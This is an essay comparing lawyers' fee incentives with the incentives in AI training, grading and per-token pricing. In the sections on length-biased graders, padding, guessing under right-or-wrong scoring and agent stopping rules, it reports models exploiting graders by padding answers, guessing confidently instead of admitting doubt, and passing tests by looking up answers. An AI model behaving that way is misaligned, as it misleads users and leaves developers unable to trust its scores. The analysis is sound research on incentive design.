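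On 45 test problems, the model rewarded for each correct step wrote solutions whose number of steps differed from the reference by an average of 6.49, compared with 3.64 for the model trained only on final answers. The step-rewarded model sometimes repeated steps, and Palandye and colleagues suggest that the reward encouraged it to write too many. But only 64% of its steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the other model. The extra steps seem to have lowered the share of matching steps, which the reward was meant to increase, so they look more like a failure of training than a way to earn more reward.

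### Graders who like long answers

Developers often train models on the judgments of people or other AI models, who compare whole answers and choose the better one. Nobody pays for length in this arrangement, but a grader may take length as a sign of quality. Suppose a grader's score is equivalent to

quality + 0.002 × (number of words).

Another 300 words add 0.6 points for length. If they make the answer repetitive and reduce its quality score by 0.4 points, the total score still rises by 0.2, so training favours the longer answer.

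In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested AI graders on deliberately padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude both preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. All three models are now old, and the gap between them suggests that better graders are harder to fool this way.

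The preference for longer answers affects models trained on such judgments. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that increases in reward during this training came largely from longer answers. When they replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, they reproduced most of the measured improvement. Some of that improvement may be real, because a longer answer can be more complete, but the graders who measured it may also have preferred longer answers.

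A developer can correct statistically for graders' preference for longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates which answer a grader would have preferred if both had been equally long. Before the correction, one model's win rate against a fixed rival ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on whether its instructions asked for short or long answers. The correction reduced the range to about 10 percentage points. It also removes credit for length that made an answer better, unless the developer can tell useful length from padding.

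### Long wrong answers

A model can learn to pad even when a verifier checks only the final answer and gives every wrong answer the same score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced this to a detail of the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Training adjusts the probability of each token in an attempt by an amount proportional to

(attempt's reward − average reward) ÷ (number of tokens in the attempt).

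Dividing by length is meant to stop long attempts from dominating training. In the earlier example of eight attempts, each wrong one scored 0.25 below the average. Training would weaken each token by 0.0005 in a wrong attempt of 500 tokens, but by only 0.000125 in one of 2,000 tokens.

Suppose a model can't solve a problem and guesses wrong, either after 500 tokens or after rambling for 2,000. Because training divides the penalty by the length of the answer, it discourages the first words of the short answer four times as strongly as the first words of the long one. Over many such problems, the model becomes relatively more likely to ramble. When answers are right, training favors short ones, because the reward is also divided by length and so strengthens each token of a short answer more.

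Liu and colleagues replaced each attempt's length in the formula with a single constant. Wrong answers then grew less during training, and accuracy held up. This makes the increasing length of R1-Zero's solutions harder to interpret. Some of the increase probably came from checking work and trying other approaches, which can help on hard problems, and some may have come from the original formula. Reporting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately would help separate these causes.

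This kind of padding has no close equivalent in law. A contingency lawyer who is bound to lose earns nothing for the hours already worked, and so has good reason to stop. The model's wrong answers also earn nothing, but it learns to make them longer because training divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A penalty on length could hide the problem, but changing the divisor removes the cause.

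### AI services sold by the token

Most companies that sell access to AI models charge a fixed price per token, so customers pay for work almost as clients on an hourly fee do. The agent here is the company, which has an ordinary interest in money, so the doubts about whether a model wants its reward don't apply. The company usually sets the terms, whereas economists normally assume that the customer designs the contract.

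An AI provider could report more tokens than the model produced, much as a lawyer could inflate a timesheet. The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider bills for four. The customer sees the same word either way. Competition may make this worse, because a provider that advertises half the usual price per token and reports twice as many tokens earns as much per answer and attracts more customers.

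Velasco and colleagues estimated how much a provider could overcharge even if it had to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token. In simulations with one small model, the maximum overcharge was 11.2% when the settings let the model choose from a very wide range of tokens. Narrowing the range reduced it to 1.8% and then 0.28%. These figures aren't evidence that any company overcharges this way.

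The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. If a provider can never gain by misreporting how a text was divided into tokens, every possible division must cost the same. One such division makes each character a separate token, so the price of any text must equal the total price of its characters. If all characters cost the same, the customer pays for the number of characters.

The drawback of charging by the character is that the provider's costs still depend on tokens. Say it charges $2.50 per million characters and spends $5 on computing per million tokens. Text with four characters per token costs $1.25 per million characters to produce, half the price, while text with two characters per token costs $2.50 and leaves no profit. Languages differ in how many characters they average per token, so a provider might come to prefer some customers to others.

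Another remedy keeps the price per token but has an outside auditor check the count. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, assume that the auditor can see the model's token probabilities and so estimate how many tokens it would normally use for a given text. The auditor starts with a suspicion score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

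new score = old score × (1 + *λE*).

An audit can check for overreported tokens by keeping a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + *λE* after each answer. *E* is the number of tokens reported minus the number expected, and *λ* controls how strongly each answer counts. If the provider overreports every answer by two tokens and *λ* is 0.05, the score grows by 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 answers. For an honest provider, *E* averages zero, and the chance that the score ever passes 20 is at most 5%. In experiments, the audit detected simulated cheating within about 70 answers.

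Neither remedy deals with a provider that makes the model write more than the customer needs, which resembles a lawyer doing needless work, because the extra tokens are real and a longer answer also has more characters. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that, on four models, each method they tested made answers more than 10.2 times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. The longest answers read less naturally, so a provider would probably have to settle for a smaller increase in length.

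Chen and colleagues also built an audit that customers can run without access to the provider's systems. It measures how much longer answers get when the customer asks for more detail, on the theory that a service already lengthening its answers has less room to add to them. In tests, the audit detected about 85% of manipulated services and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal ones. It flagged seven of 15 real services.

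That result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that seven companies were cheating, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them. They might flag a company that tells its model to be thorough as well as one that wants to sell more tokens. Choi's expert client faces a similar difficulty with a law firm whose research is more thorough than the case requires.

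Payment by result would remove the reason to lengthen answers. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose it for a different problem, which is that a provider might secretly use a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. Suppose the good model costs 3 cents per answer and writes code that passes its tests 80% of the time, while the cheap model costs 1 cent and passes 50% of the time. If the customer pays *P* cents only for code that passes, the provider does better with the good model when

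0.8*P* − 3 > 0.5*P* − 1,

which means that *P* must be more than about 6.7 cents. If unreliable tests narrow the pass rates to 70% and 55%, *P* must be more than 13.3 cents. The customer can make up for a poor measure of quality by paying more, up to a point.

Under this contract, extra tokens cost the provider money and earn nothing unless they help the code pass its tests. Conversation has no such tests, so Saig and colleagues had an AI judge score the answers. Among the simple contracts they preferred, the best one paid nothing for a poor answer, a fixed amount for an ordinary one and a bonus for an exceptional one. If the judge prefers long answers, padding becomes profitable again whenever it raises the expected payment by more than the extra tokens cost.

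## Whether paying for results changes the risks taken

Payment by result removes the reason to stretch out the work, but makes pay depend on chance. A lawyer on a contingency fee can reduce that risk by refusing cases, so the fee first affects which clients get a lawyer at all.

### The odds a lawyer needs

Suppose a claim would pay $60,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and would take 100 hours of work. If the lawyer could earn $75 an hour elsewhere, the case costs $7,500 in lost earnings, win or lose. A one-third share of a win is $20,000. With *p* as the chance of winning, the lawyer comes out ahead on average only if

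20,000*p* > 7,500,

which means that *p* must be above 37.5%.

But a client who owes nothing after a loss and keeps $40,000 after a win would sue at any odds, leaving aside the trouble of suing. A lawyer paid by the hour also has no financial reason to refuse the case, however weak. Someone who paid for all the work and kept the whole award would sue if the chance of winning was above 12.5%. A lawyer on a one-third share will turn down claims with a chance between 12.5% and 37.5%, even though they are worth more than the lawyer's time.

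In general, the chance has to exceed *wh*/(*sR*), where *wh* is the value of the lawyer's time, *s* is the lawyer's share and *R* is the recovery. The table gives this minimum chance for 100 hours of work.

| Lawyer's share | $60,000 claim | $30,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.5% | Never worth taking |
| 25% | 50% | Never worth taking |
| One third | 37.5% | 75% |
| 40% | 31% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

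A client with a weak case could attract a lawyer by offering a larger share of any money recovered, and this sometimes happens. Kritzer surveyed Wisconsin lawyers in 1995 and reports in *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees* that about 60% of their cases carried a flat one-third fee, while 31% had a percentage that varied, usually with how far the case went. One lawyer would take certain risky cases only if the client agreed to pay 50% should the case go to trial. Another charged 5% or less when fault was obvious, the injury was severe and the insurer quickly offered all that the policy allowed.

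These calculations leave out the cost of defending a suit. *An Empirical Examination of the Equal Protection Challenge to Contingency Fee Restrictions* (Dwyer, 2006) cites figures from the American Medical Association, which campaigned for limits on malpractice suits. Defending a claim cost an average of $17,408 if it was dropped or dismissed and $87,720 if the defendant won at trial. Plaintiffs and their lawyers don't count that money when deciding whether to sue, so 12.5% is probably too low a standard for society as a whole.

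### How many people lawyers turn away

The average lawyer in Kritzer's survey accepted 49% of the people who came with a possible case. Busier practices were choosier, so the lawyers together accepted only 34% of all contacts. The few practices with more than 1,000 contacts a year accepted 8%. In a later survey of injury lawyers in Texas, about a quarter of calls led to an agreement.

The reasons for refusal mostly match the rule. In Wisconsin, 47% of refusals were for doubtful liability, meaning a low *p*, and 17% were for damages too small to pay for the work, meaning a low *R*. Another 13% were for both. Most of the rest were for reasons unrelated to the odds or the money at stake, such as the case being outside the lawyer's field.

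Medical malpractice lawyers refuse far more cases. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) reports a national survey in which over 75% of these lawyers rejected more than 90% of the cases they screened. They still often lose the cases they take. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, citing Kritzer, report that 42.9% of malpractice cases brought the lawyer no fee, compared with 3% of car accident cases.

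The 3% is compatible with lawyers accepting anything above 37.5%, because that figure describes the weakest case worth taking, and a lawyer with limited hours takes the best ones first. Most car accident cases are also safe in that they bring in some money. Kritzer argues that the main uncertainty in most contingency work is how much a case will bring, how long it will take and what it will cost. One lawyer he observed demanded $200,000 and settled for $60,000 on the eve of trial, after spending about 300 hours on the case. After paying for a paralegal's time, the lawyer made about $40 an hour, compared with a nominal rate of $175.

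None of these surveys can show how many rejected callers had good claims. Shepherd argues that the economics of litigation force lawyers to refuse legitimate cases, as the rule predicts for odds between 12.5% and 37.5%. But some callers must have had no case, and some will have found another lawyer.

### What happens when the law limits the share

A legal limit on the lawyer's percentage should change which cases go forward. Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, looked for this effect in two data sets. The first covered a cross-section of states in 1992, some with limits and some without. They used a difference-in-differences test, the kind of subtraction Lee used in North Carolina. The second covered malpractice claims in Florida before and after a 1985 law limited fees there.

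Tabarrok's *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (Marginal Revolution, 2005) reports that plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases before trial, without a settlement, in states that restricted contingency fees, compared with 5% in states where lawyers could take their usual third. Malpractice settlements took 22% longer in the restricting states, and in Florida settlement times rose by 13% in the 300 days after its fee rules changed.

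Helland and Tabarrok think that contingency lawyers screen out weak cases. When the law limits their percentage, some charge by the hour instead, which gives them little reason to turn weak cases away. More weak cases then start, and plaintiffs drop them once the weakness becomes clear. Screening also helps clients, according to passages from the two economists' 2005 book reprinted in The Legal Examiner. If no lawyer will take a case for a share of the winnings, the client learns something about the odds from people who can judge them.

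The legal blogger Giacalone (2005), in *trivializing economics (Tabarrok and Helland)*, cited Walter Olson and the law professor Lester Brickman in objecting that nobody had shown that lawyers switch from contingency fees to hourly ones. Most injury clients can't pay by the hour, which is why contingency fees arose. In an earlier post, *fees of the assumption* (2005), Giacalone also complained that the two economists' examples gave lawyers a 50% chance of winning, when injury lawyers may win as many as 90% of their cases. This second complaint is relevant to whether the fees are too high, but it doesn't count against the screening theory, because careful screening would produce a high success rate.

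In *More on Contingent Fees*, Tabarrok compared the switch to a ban on tipping. If waiters could no longer receive tips, their wages would rise, and nobody would find that odd. He added that the main results were empirical and didn't depend on the theory, and he conceded that they could have other explanations.

The critics' argument seems stronger. A restaurant can replace tips with wages because its customers can pay either way, but an injured person without savings cannot pay a lawyer in cash instead of a share of future winnings. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar also describe a 2009 survey by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which put hypothetical malpractice cases to nearly 1,000 injury lawyers in 42 states and the District of Columbia. It provides some evidence of how lawyers respond to a cap, since limits on fees made them less likely to say they would accept a case. The table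 above predicts this for lawyers who stay on contingency, because cutting the fee from one third to 20% raises the odds of winning they need from 37.5% to 62.5%. Lawyers who could easily switch to hourly fees would have less need to refuse cases.

This is puzzling, because choosier lawyers should drop fewer cases. One possible explanation is that lawyers learn more about a case after accepting it. Suppose a lawyer with a 20% share takes the $60,000 claim, thinking it has a 70% chance of winning. After 20 hours, a witness turns out to be unreliable and the chance falls to 45%. Finishing would take another 80 hours, worth $6,000, for an average fee of $5,400, so the lawyer drops the case. With a one-third share, the average fee would be $9,000 and the lawyer would continue. If so, the cap leads to more dropped cases without anyone charging by the hour, and the dropped cases aren't junk. Danzon's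 estimate that caps raised the share of malpractice claims dropped without payment is consistent with both explanations.

The explanation doesn't obviously account for the slower settlements, while Helland and Tabarrok's theory does. However, states that limit fees may differ from others in ways their test misses, and the Florida comparison cannot separate the limit's effect from that of anything else that changed there at about the same time. The study provides fairly good evidence that limits on contingency fees were associated with more abandoned cases, but much weaker evidence that many more weak cases had been filed.

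### Long shots with large prizes

By contrast, the US Congressional Budget Office suggested in a 2004 report, which Dwyer cites, that contingency fees encourage lawyers to take many cases with a low probability of success and use the fees from those they win to cover the cost of those they lose.

A lawyer who receives a third of any winnings has no financial reason to take a long shot on a claim of ordinary size. A 5% chance at $60,000 would bring the lawyer $1,000 on average for $7,500 worth of work. A 5% chance at $6 million could be worth taking, however. If that case needed 1,000 hours, worth $75,000, the lawyer's average fee would be $100,000, and any chance of winning above 3.75% would more than cover the work. The lawyer would need enough money to absorb repeated losses, because someone who took 20 such cases would have a 36% chance of losing them all.

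Injury firms depend on large cases. *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice* (Hyman, Black and Silver, 2015) covers about 43,000 paid cases at 124 firms, which earned $1.1 billion in fees. At the 25 firms with more than 250 paid cases, the top 1% of cases brought in between 4% and 54% of all fees. The 54% was at a Texas firm with 2,751 paid cases over 23 years, where the median fee was about $3,000 and the average about $19,000. By those figures, about 28 cases earned the firm roughly $1 million each, or about one a year.

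This doesn't settle whether the firms took cases they would probably lose. A large case can also be a strong one, such as a claim against a truck driver who ran a red light and paralysed someone. Hyman and his co-authors counted cases that paid, so their study can't show what odds the lawyers faced at the start. It can't show the costs they faced either, because the firms with detailed records didn't track hours. The sample is also unusual. A few firms agreed to share their records, and most of the others are in the data only because one of those firms referred cases to them.

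The figures do show why a lawyer might accept some cases at poor odds, which the chance of winning alone would not explain. Contingency fees discourage lawyers from taking cases they will probably lose when the possible award is ordinary, but may encourage them to take such cases when it is very large.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A verifier that returns only pass or fail gives a model more reason to gamble than a lawyer has, even though it offers no very large reward, because the model loses nothing by being wrong.

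Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A student who has no idea of the answer should still guess, because a guess with chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right, is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nearly all the popular AI tests they reviewed scored this way, which makes a model that guesses look better than one that admits ignorance.

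OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half. The last three columns show points per 100 questions under three penalties for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
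| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

Without a penalty, the model that was wrong about three times as often scores slightly higher. With either penalty it scores far lower, although a model that declined every question would have beaten both. The models might have answered less often if they had been told about a penalty.

Suppose a model being trained with the same scoring makes eight attempts at a question it can't really answer. It declines four times and guesses four times, and one guess happens to be right. The average reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess scores 0.875 above average and the other seven attempts score 0.125 below it. Training therefore discourages honest refusals as much as wrong guesses and strongly encourages the lucky guess.

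If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the rewards total −8 and average −1. The lucky guess is then 2 points above the average, each wrong guess is 2 points below it, and each refusal is 1 point above it. Training now favours declining on this question, where guesses are right only a quarter of the time.

With a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, answering is better than declining when

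*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a 1-point penalty lowers that threshold to 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions.

The lawyer's rule has the same form. In the $60,000 case, after subtracting the value of their time, the lawyer gains $12,500 from a win and loses $7,500 from a defeat. If the gain counts as 1 point, the loss counts as 0.6, so the lawyer breaks even when the chance of winning is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. The lawyer's time works as a penalty for being wrong. A model scored 1 or 0 has no such penalty, like the contingency client, who would try at any odds. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss lawyers, so this comparison is an inference from the two formulas.

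### Training models to admit doubt

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced false answers by 28.9% and improved an overall measure of truthfulness by 21.1% across four sets of factual questions. By the formula above, a model trained this way should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

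A single threshold suits some uses better than others. Someone looking for ideas may want an answer that is 30% likely to be right, and a pharmacist checking a dose won't want one that is 80% likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model give an answer along with its confidence, *q*, and rewarded it with

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a penalty for misplaced confidence. A model that says 90% loses only 0.01 points if it is right but 0.81 if it is wrong.

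If an answer has chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* equals *p*. When the true chance is 40%, for example, the model receives 0.16 on average for stating 40% and −0.09 for stating 90%. A model that states the true chance receives *p*² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This incentive depends on the reward's first term, which is for correctness. If the developer rewarded only accurate confidence, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0%.

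Damani and colleagues measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the error was 0.37 after ordinary training on right answers and 0.03 after training with the new reward. On maths problems it fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. The improvement was less complete on kinds of questions the model had not trained on, where its stated confidence was still often well off. The experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

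A stated confidence level is more informative than a lawyer's decision to accept a case, which shows the client only that the odds are good enough for the lawyer. A stated level also lets the person who will bear the loss decide what odds are good enough.

### What a wrong answer should cost

A developer who scores answers as right, wrong or declined has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer, and the legal evidence suggests being careful about whose costs it includes. The lawyer's 0.6 points reflect the value of the lawyer's time and the size of the share, but not what a lawsuit costs the defendant or what a refused client loses. A developer can include everyone's costs. If a right answer saves a user $10 and a wrong one costs $30, a wrong answer should lose 3 points for each point a right answer earns, whatever the answer costs to produce.

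A length penalty resembles the hours a lawyer must spend on a case, but it does little to discourage guessing, because a guess can be very short. "12 March" takes no more tokens than "I don't know". The penalty may even encourage the model to guess early instead of working out whether it knows the answer.

Too large a penalty discourages useful work. Contingency lawyers refuse claims that would be worth bringing, and only the people they turn away have any record of the loss. A model with a 75% threshold will likewise withhold many answers that are 60% likely to be right, including some that a user would have welcomed and could easily have checked. Developers would notice this only if they measured how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

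The danger is greater early in training. With a 3-point penalty for errors, a model that solves a type of problem 20% of the time earns an average of −2.2 points per attempt. It does better by declining, and may stop trying before it has learned to solve those problems. When a program checks every attempt and nobody relies on the wrong ones, a failed attempt does little harm and a lucky success can teach the model something, so scoring attempts 1 or 0 is reasonable. A developer could score this way while the model is learning to solve problems, then add a penalty for errors, or a reward for accurate confidence, before people start to depend on the answers. None of the experiments described here shows how well that order would work.

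Neither remedy improves the check. A model that passed the four date tests by looking up the answers could truthfully report a 100% chance of passing, and a user would take that to mean the program works.

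## When the agent settles or stops

A lawyer who takes a case on a contingency fee must later decide when to end it. Most of these cases settle, and the standard criticism is that lawyers settle them too early and for too little.

### The argument that lawyers settle too early

In the earlier worked example, the lawyer took $6,000 instead of working another 40 hours, because the lawyer would have borne the whole cost of those hours for a third of the gain. Calandrillo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a claim that would bring $100,000 if it succeeded at trial. The chance of winning is 60%, and the trial would cost the lawyer $15,000. With a one-third share, the lawyer expects $20,000 from the trial, or $5,000 after costs. A settlement of $15,000 would also pay the lawyer $5,000. The client expects $40,000 from the trial and would need a settlement of $60,000 to receive as much. Any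 offer between $15,000 and $60,000 would therefore leave the client worse off than a trial, even though the lawyer would gain by accepting it.

That range overstates the problem, because the client again ignores the cost of the work. After that cost, the trial is worth $45,000 on average, so a lawyer should refuse offers between $15,000 and $45,000 but would still want to accept them.

The client has the legal right to refuse a settlement. Calandrillo and colleagues think this is weak protection, because the lawyer knows more than the client and chooses how to describe the odds. Settling is more attractive to a client who hears that a trial has a 60% chance of ending with nothing than to one who hears that they have a 40% chance of winning something.

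Their best evidence is the economist Terry Thomason's study of workers' compensation claims in New York. Claimants with lawyers settled more often than those without, and got less money when they did, but they won more if the claim went to a hearing. However, the study doesn't compare contingency fees with hourly ones. People with doubtful claims may also be more likely to hire a lawyer and to settle for less.

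### How the other side responds

A settlement also depends on what the defendant will pay, and a defendant will pay less to avoid a trial if the plaintiff's lawyer wouldn't work hard at it. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001) show in *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers* that this effect can reverse the usual conclusion.

In their example, a win at trial is worth $15,000 and the lawyer's time is worth $100 an hour. The chance of winning is 30% with 10 hours of trial work and 90% with 90 hours. A trial would cost the defendant $3,000 with 60% probability and $15,000 otherwise, and only the defendant knows which. The plaintiff's side makes one settlement demand, and the defendant either pays it or goes to trial.

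A well-informed client paying by the hour would buy all 90 hours, because the last 80 cost $8,000 and add $9,000 to the average award. A lawyer paid 25% of the award would stop after 10 hours, because the other 80 would add only $2,250 to the fee.

| | Informed client paying by the hour | Lawyer on a 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work if the case goes to trial | 90 | 10 |
| Most a defendant with low costs would pay | $16,500 | $7,500 |
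| Most a defendant with high costs would pay | $28,500 | $19,500 |
| Best settlement demand | $16,500 | $19,500 |
| Chance that the defendant accepts | 100% | 40% |

The lawyer could demand $7,500, which every defendant would accept, and earn $1,875. Demanding $19,500 usually leads to a trial but earns the lawyer slightly more, an average of $2,025. The contingency lawyer therefore asks for more than the informed client would and settles less often.

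The contingency client still does much worse, keeping an average of $7,875 compared with the other client's $16,500, because the lawyer wouldn't work the 80 hours that would have frightened the defendant into paying. A small change would also undo the reversal. If the chance of high defence costs fell from 40% to 36%, the lawyer would do better to demand $7,500 and settle every case cheaply, as the standard argument predicts. Polinsky and Rubinfeld claim only that lawyers could settle too rarely, and don't estimate how often this happens.

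Who decides whether to settle also matters. In *How Would You Like to Pay for That?*, Bebchuk and Guzman (1996) consider a client who expects $1,000 from a trial that would take $250 of a lawyer's time. If the client pays by the hour, the client will accept an offer of $750. A contingency client pays nothing extra for the trial, so they can hold out for $1,000. This advantage depends on the client controlling the settlement, and Bebchuk and Guzman acknowledge that lawyers often control it instead.

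Leshem (2009), in *Contingent Fees, Signaling and Settlement Authority*, argues that the client may gain by letting the lawyer decide whether to settle. Suppose the plaintiff's side knows how strong its case is and the defendant doesn't. A trial is especially costly for a contingency lawyer, so the lawyer has more to lose by bluffing. The defendant can therefore believe a high demand more readily and reject it less often. But Leshem assumes that the client can monitor the lawyer's effort, which removes the problem that produces Polinsky and Rubinfeld's result.

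### Waiting until just before trial

The lodestar encourages lawyers to settle late, because the fee grows with the hours. The lawyer in a class action still gets nothing after losing at trial, however. Let *S* be the fees built up before the trial, *L* the fees that the trial would add and *p* the chance of winning. Going to trial pays better than settling only if

*p*(*S* + *L*) > *S*.

If a lawyer has built up $200,000 in fees and would earn another $50,000 at trial, with even odds of winning, going to trial is worth $125,000 on average, much less than the $200,000 already built up. The lawyer does best by negotiating until just before the trial and then settling. Because the fee depends on hours, the lawyer then has little reason to hold out for a good settlement.

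Helland and Klick (2006), in *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, looked for this pattern in 407 class actions that ended in four federal court districts between mid-1992 and mid-1994. They could not observe what fee each lawyer expected, so as a proxy they used the share of each court office's cases in which judges had calculated a lodestar. Settlements tended to come early where that share was low, while in offices with a higher share, fewer came six to twelve months before the trial date and more came in the last six months.

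Their main estimate can be written as

0.087 − 0.156 × (lodestar share).

A positive result means cases settle at a higher rate when the trial is further away. Each additional month before the trial was associated with a settlement rate about 9% higher in a court that never used the lodestar, and would be associated with a rate about 7% lower in a court that always used it.

No court in the data came close to always using the lodestar. The estimated effect turns negative only when the lodestar's share passes 56%. Just one office was above that, at 59%, and the predicted effect there is almost zero. The main result is therefore better evidence that the lodestar weakens the tendency to settle early than that it makes lawyers wait.

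Even that evidence is thin. The main effect is statistically significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%, although the difference between the last six months and the six before them is significant at the 5% level. Four court offices supplied 363 of the 407 cases, so any other difference between those courts could explain the pattern. Only about 17% of the sample had a trial date. Helland and Klick urge some caution because there were so few offices.

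The study also doesn't show whether the classes got better or worse settlements by waiting. Early settlements under a percentage fee don't necessarily mean that lawyers are putting their own interests ahead of their clients'. Helland and Klick point out that the same timing appears in a standard model of a plaintiff who handles their own case and wants to save on negotiating costs.

Paying lawyers for each day in court can also prolong a case. *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation* (Kritzer, 1987) describes a dispute in Detroit, where appointed defence lawyers had received $300 for a day of trial and $100 for appearing with a client who pleaded guilty. One judge blamed those fees for a rise in unnecessary trials, whereas under North Carolina's flat fees guilty pleas rose. The Detroit courts changed both payments to $150.

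### What settled cases bring in

Helland and colleagues examined 292,689 contingency cases in the New York City records that closed between 2004 and 2013. They found that 84% settled, 13% ended when the client abandoned the claim, and 1.3% went to a decision. Calandrillo and colleagues give a settlement rate of 96%, but they assume that every injury case without a trial settled, which counts abandoned claims as settlements.

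The average recovery was $89,168 in settled cases and $92,534 in decided ones, including the many that brought nothing. The criticism that lawyers settle for too little therefore seems weak, since a trial can easily cost more than the $3,366 difference. A cautious client would also prefer the settlements, because the median settlement was $12,000 and the median decided case brought nothing.

But the averages would show whether lawyers settle for too little only if the settled cases and the tried cases were equally strong. Suppose lawyers settle cases worth $180,000 for half their value and go to trial only with cases worth $90,000. The two averages would match, even though every client who settled lost half the value of the claim. Helland and colleagues think the similar averages may mean that the two groups differ little, though they also describe how different kinds of case could produce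 the same result. All the lawyers worked on contingency fees, so the records can't show whether hourly lawyers would have settled later or for more.

*Sunlight and Settlement Mills* (Engstrom, 2011) describes law firms whose business is quick settlement. They find injury clients through heavy advertising and settle their claims in bulk. A negotiator at one of these firms may have 200 to 300 open files, compared with 60 or 70 for most injury lawyers, and may have to meet a quota. Joe Weiss's firm in San Antonio settled thousands of claims a year, mostly for sprains and whiplash, and often within 90 to 180 days. Weiss testified that the firm reached a settlement 99% of the time. Former employees remembered no jury trials there in the 1990s.

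Clients with minor injuries seem to do fairly well. They get their money quickly. In *Run-of-the-Mill Justice*, Engstrom (2009) found that standard rates paid some of them more than their claims were worth. In *Late-Night Law Firms*, Hershovitz (2013) sees some appeal in this service for small car accidents, as long as clients understand what they are getting.

People with serious injuries do worst. A former manager at the insurer Allstate testified that the company kept a log of which lawyers fought and which gave in. One lawyer who had worked at a high-volume firm thought that some cases had settled for $10,000 to $20,000 less because the insurer knew there would be no trial. The lawyer in Polinsky and Rubinfeld's model also has a weak threat of trial but demands more, whereas these firms take the low offer and move on to the next case.

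Engstrom relied on disciplinary records and interviews with former employees, and warns that the employees are not a random sample and may misremember. The contingency fee can't be the whole explanation, because conventional firms charge about the same percentage. Danzon expected reputation to restrain lawyers. Conventional firms depend more on their reputation because they rely more on referrals, while a firm that gets its clients through television advertising can do without a good one.

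A lawyer's fee can affect the terms of a settlement as well as its timing. Kritzer's interviews about cases that ended in 1978 support the complaint that contingency fees steer cases towards money. Of the contingency lawyers, 77% said they had negotiated only over money, compared with 51% of hourly lawyers. Some of the gap arises because contingency lawyers refuse cases with no money at stake, but the figures were still 78% and 63% among cases in which the lawyer had put a money value on the stakes. Kritzer found no consistent difference in how long the two groups spent negotiating.

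### A stopping rule for AI agents

An AI agent working on a long task faces a simpler version of the lawyer's choice. Suppose its work so far has a 60% chance of being right, and another 50,000 tokens would raise that to 80%. A right result earns 1 point. Let *s* be the share of the result credited to the agent and *c* the charge for each 10,000 tokens. Continuing raises the average reward if

*s*(0.8 − 0.6) > 5*c*.

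With full credit, the agent should continue as long as the charge for 10,000 tokens is less than 0.04 points. With a lawyer's one-third share, it would stop once the charge exceeded about 0.013 points, so at any charge between those two figures it would abandon work that was worth doing.

A developer loses nothing by crediting the agent with the full gain, which should close this gap, but careless grading can reopen it. Suppose the grader accepts every right result and two out of three wrong ones. Stopping at 60% then earns 0.6 + 0.4 × ⅔, or about 0.87 points, and continuing to 80% earns about 0.93. The extra work adds only 0.067 points, a third of what it is worth, so the agent stops at a charge of 0.013, as it would with a one-third share. In the formula, *s* becomes the chance that the grader catches a wrong result.

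If every success earns the same reward, training can also favour giving up on long tasks. Suppose a success earns 1 point and the agent loses 0.002 points for every 10,000 tokens it uses. The penalty is 0.02 points for a task that takes 100,000 tokens, but 2 points for one that takes 10 million, so the agent would do better to give up on the longer task immediately. To prevent this, a developer has to offer larger rewards for longer tasks when they are worth more, just as a contingency lawyer will work longer on a larger claim.

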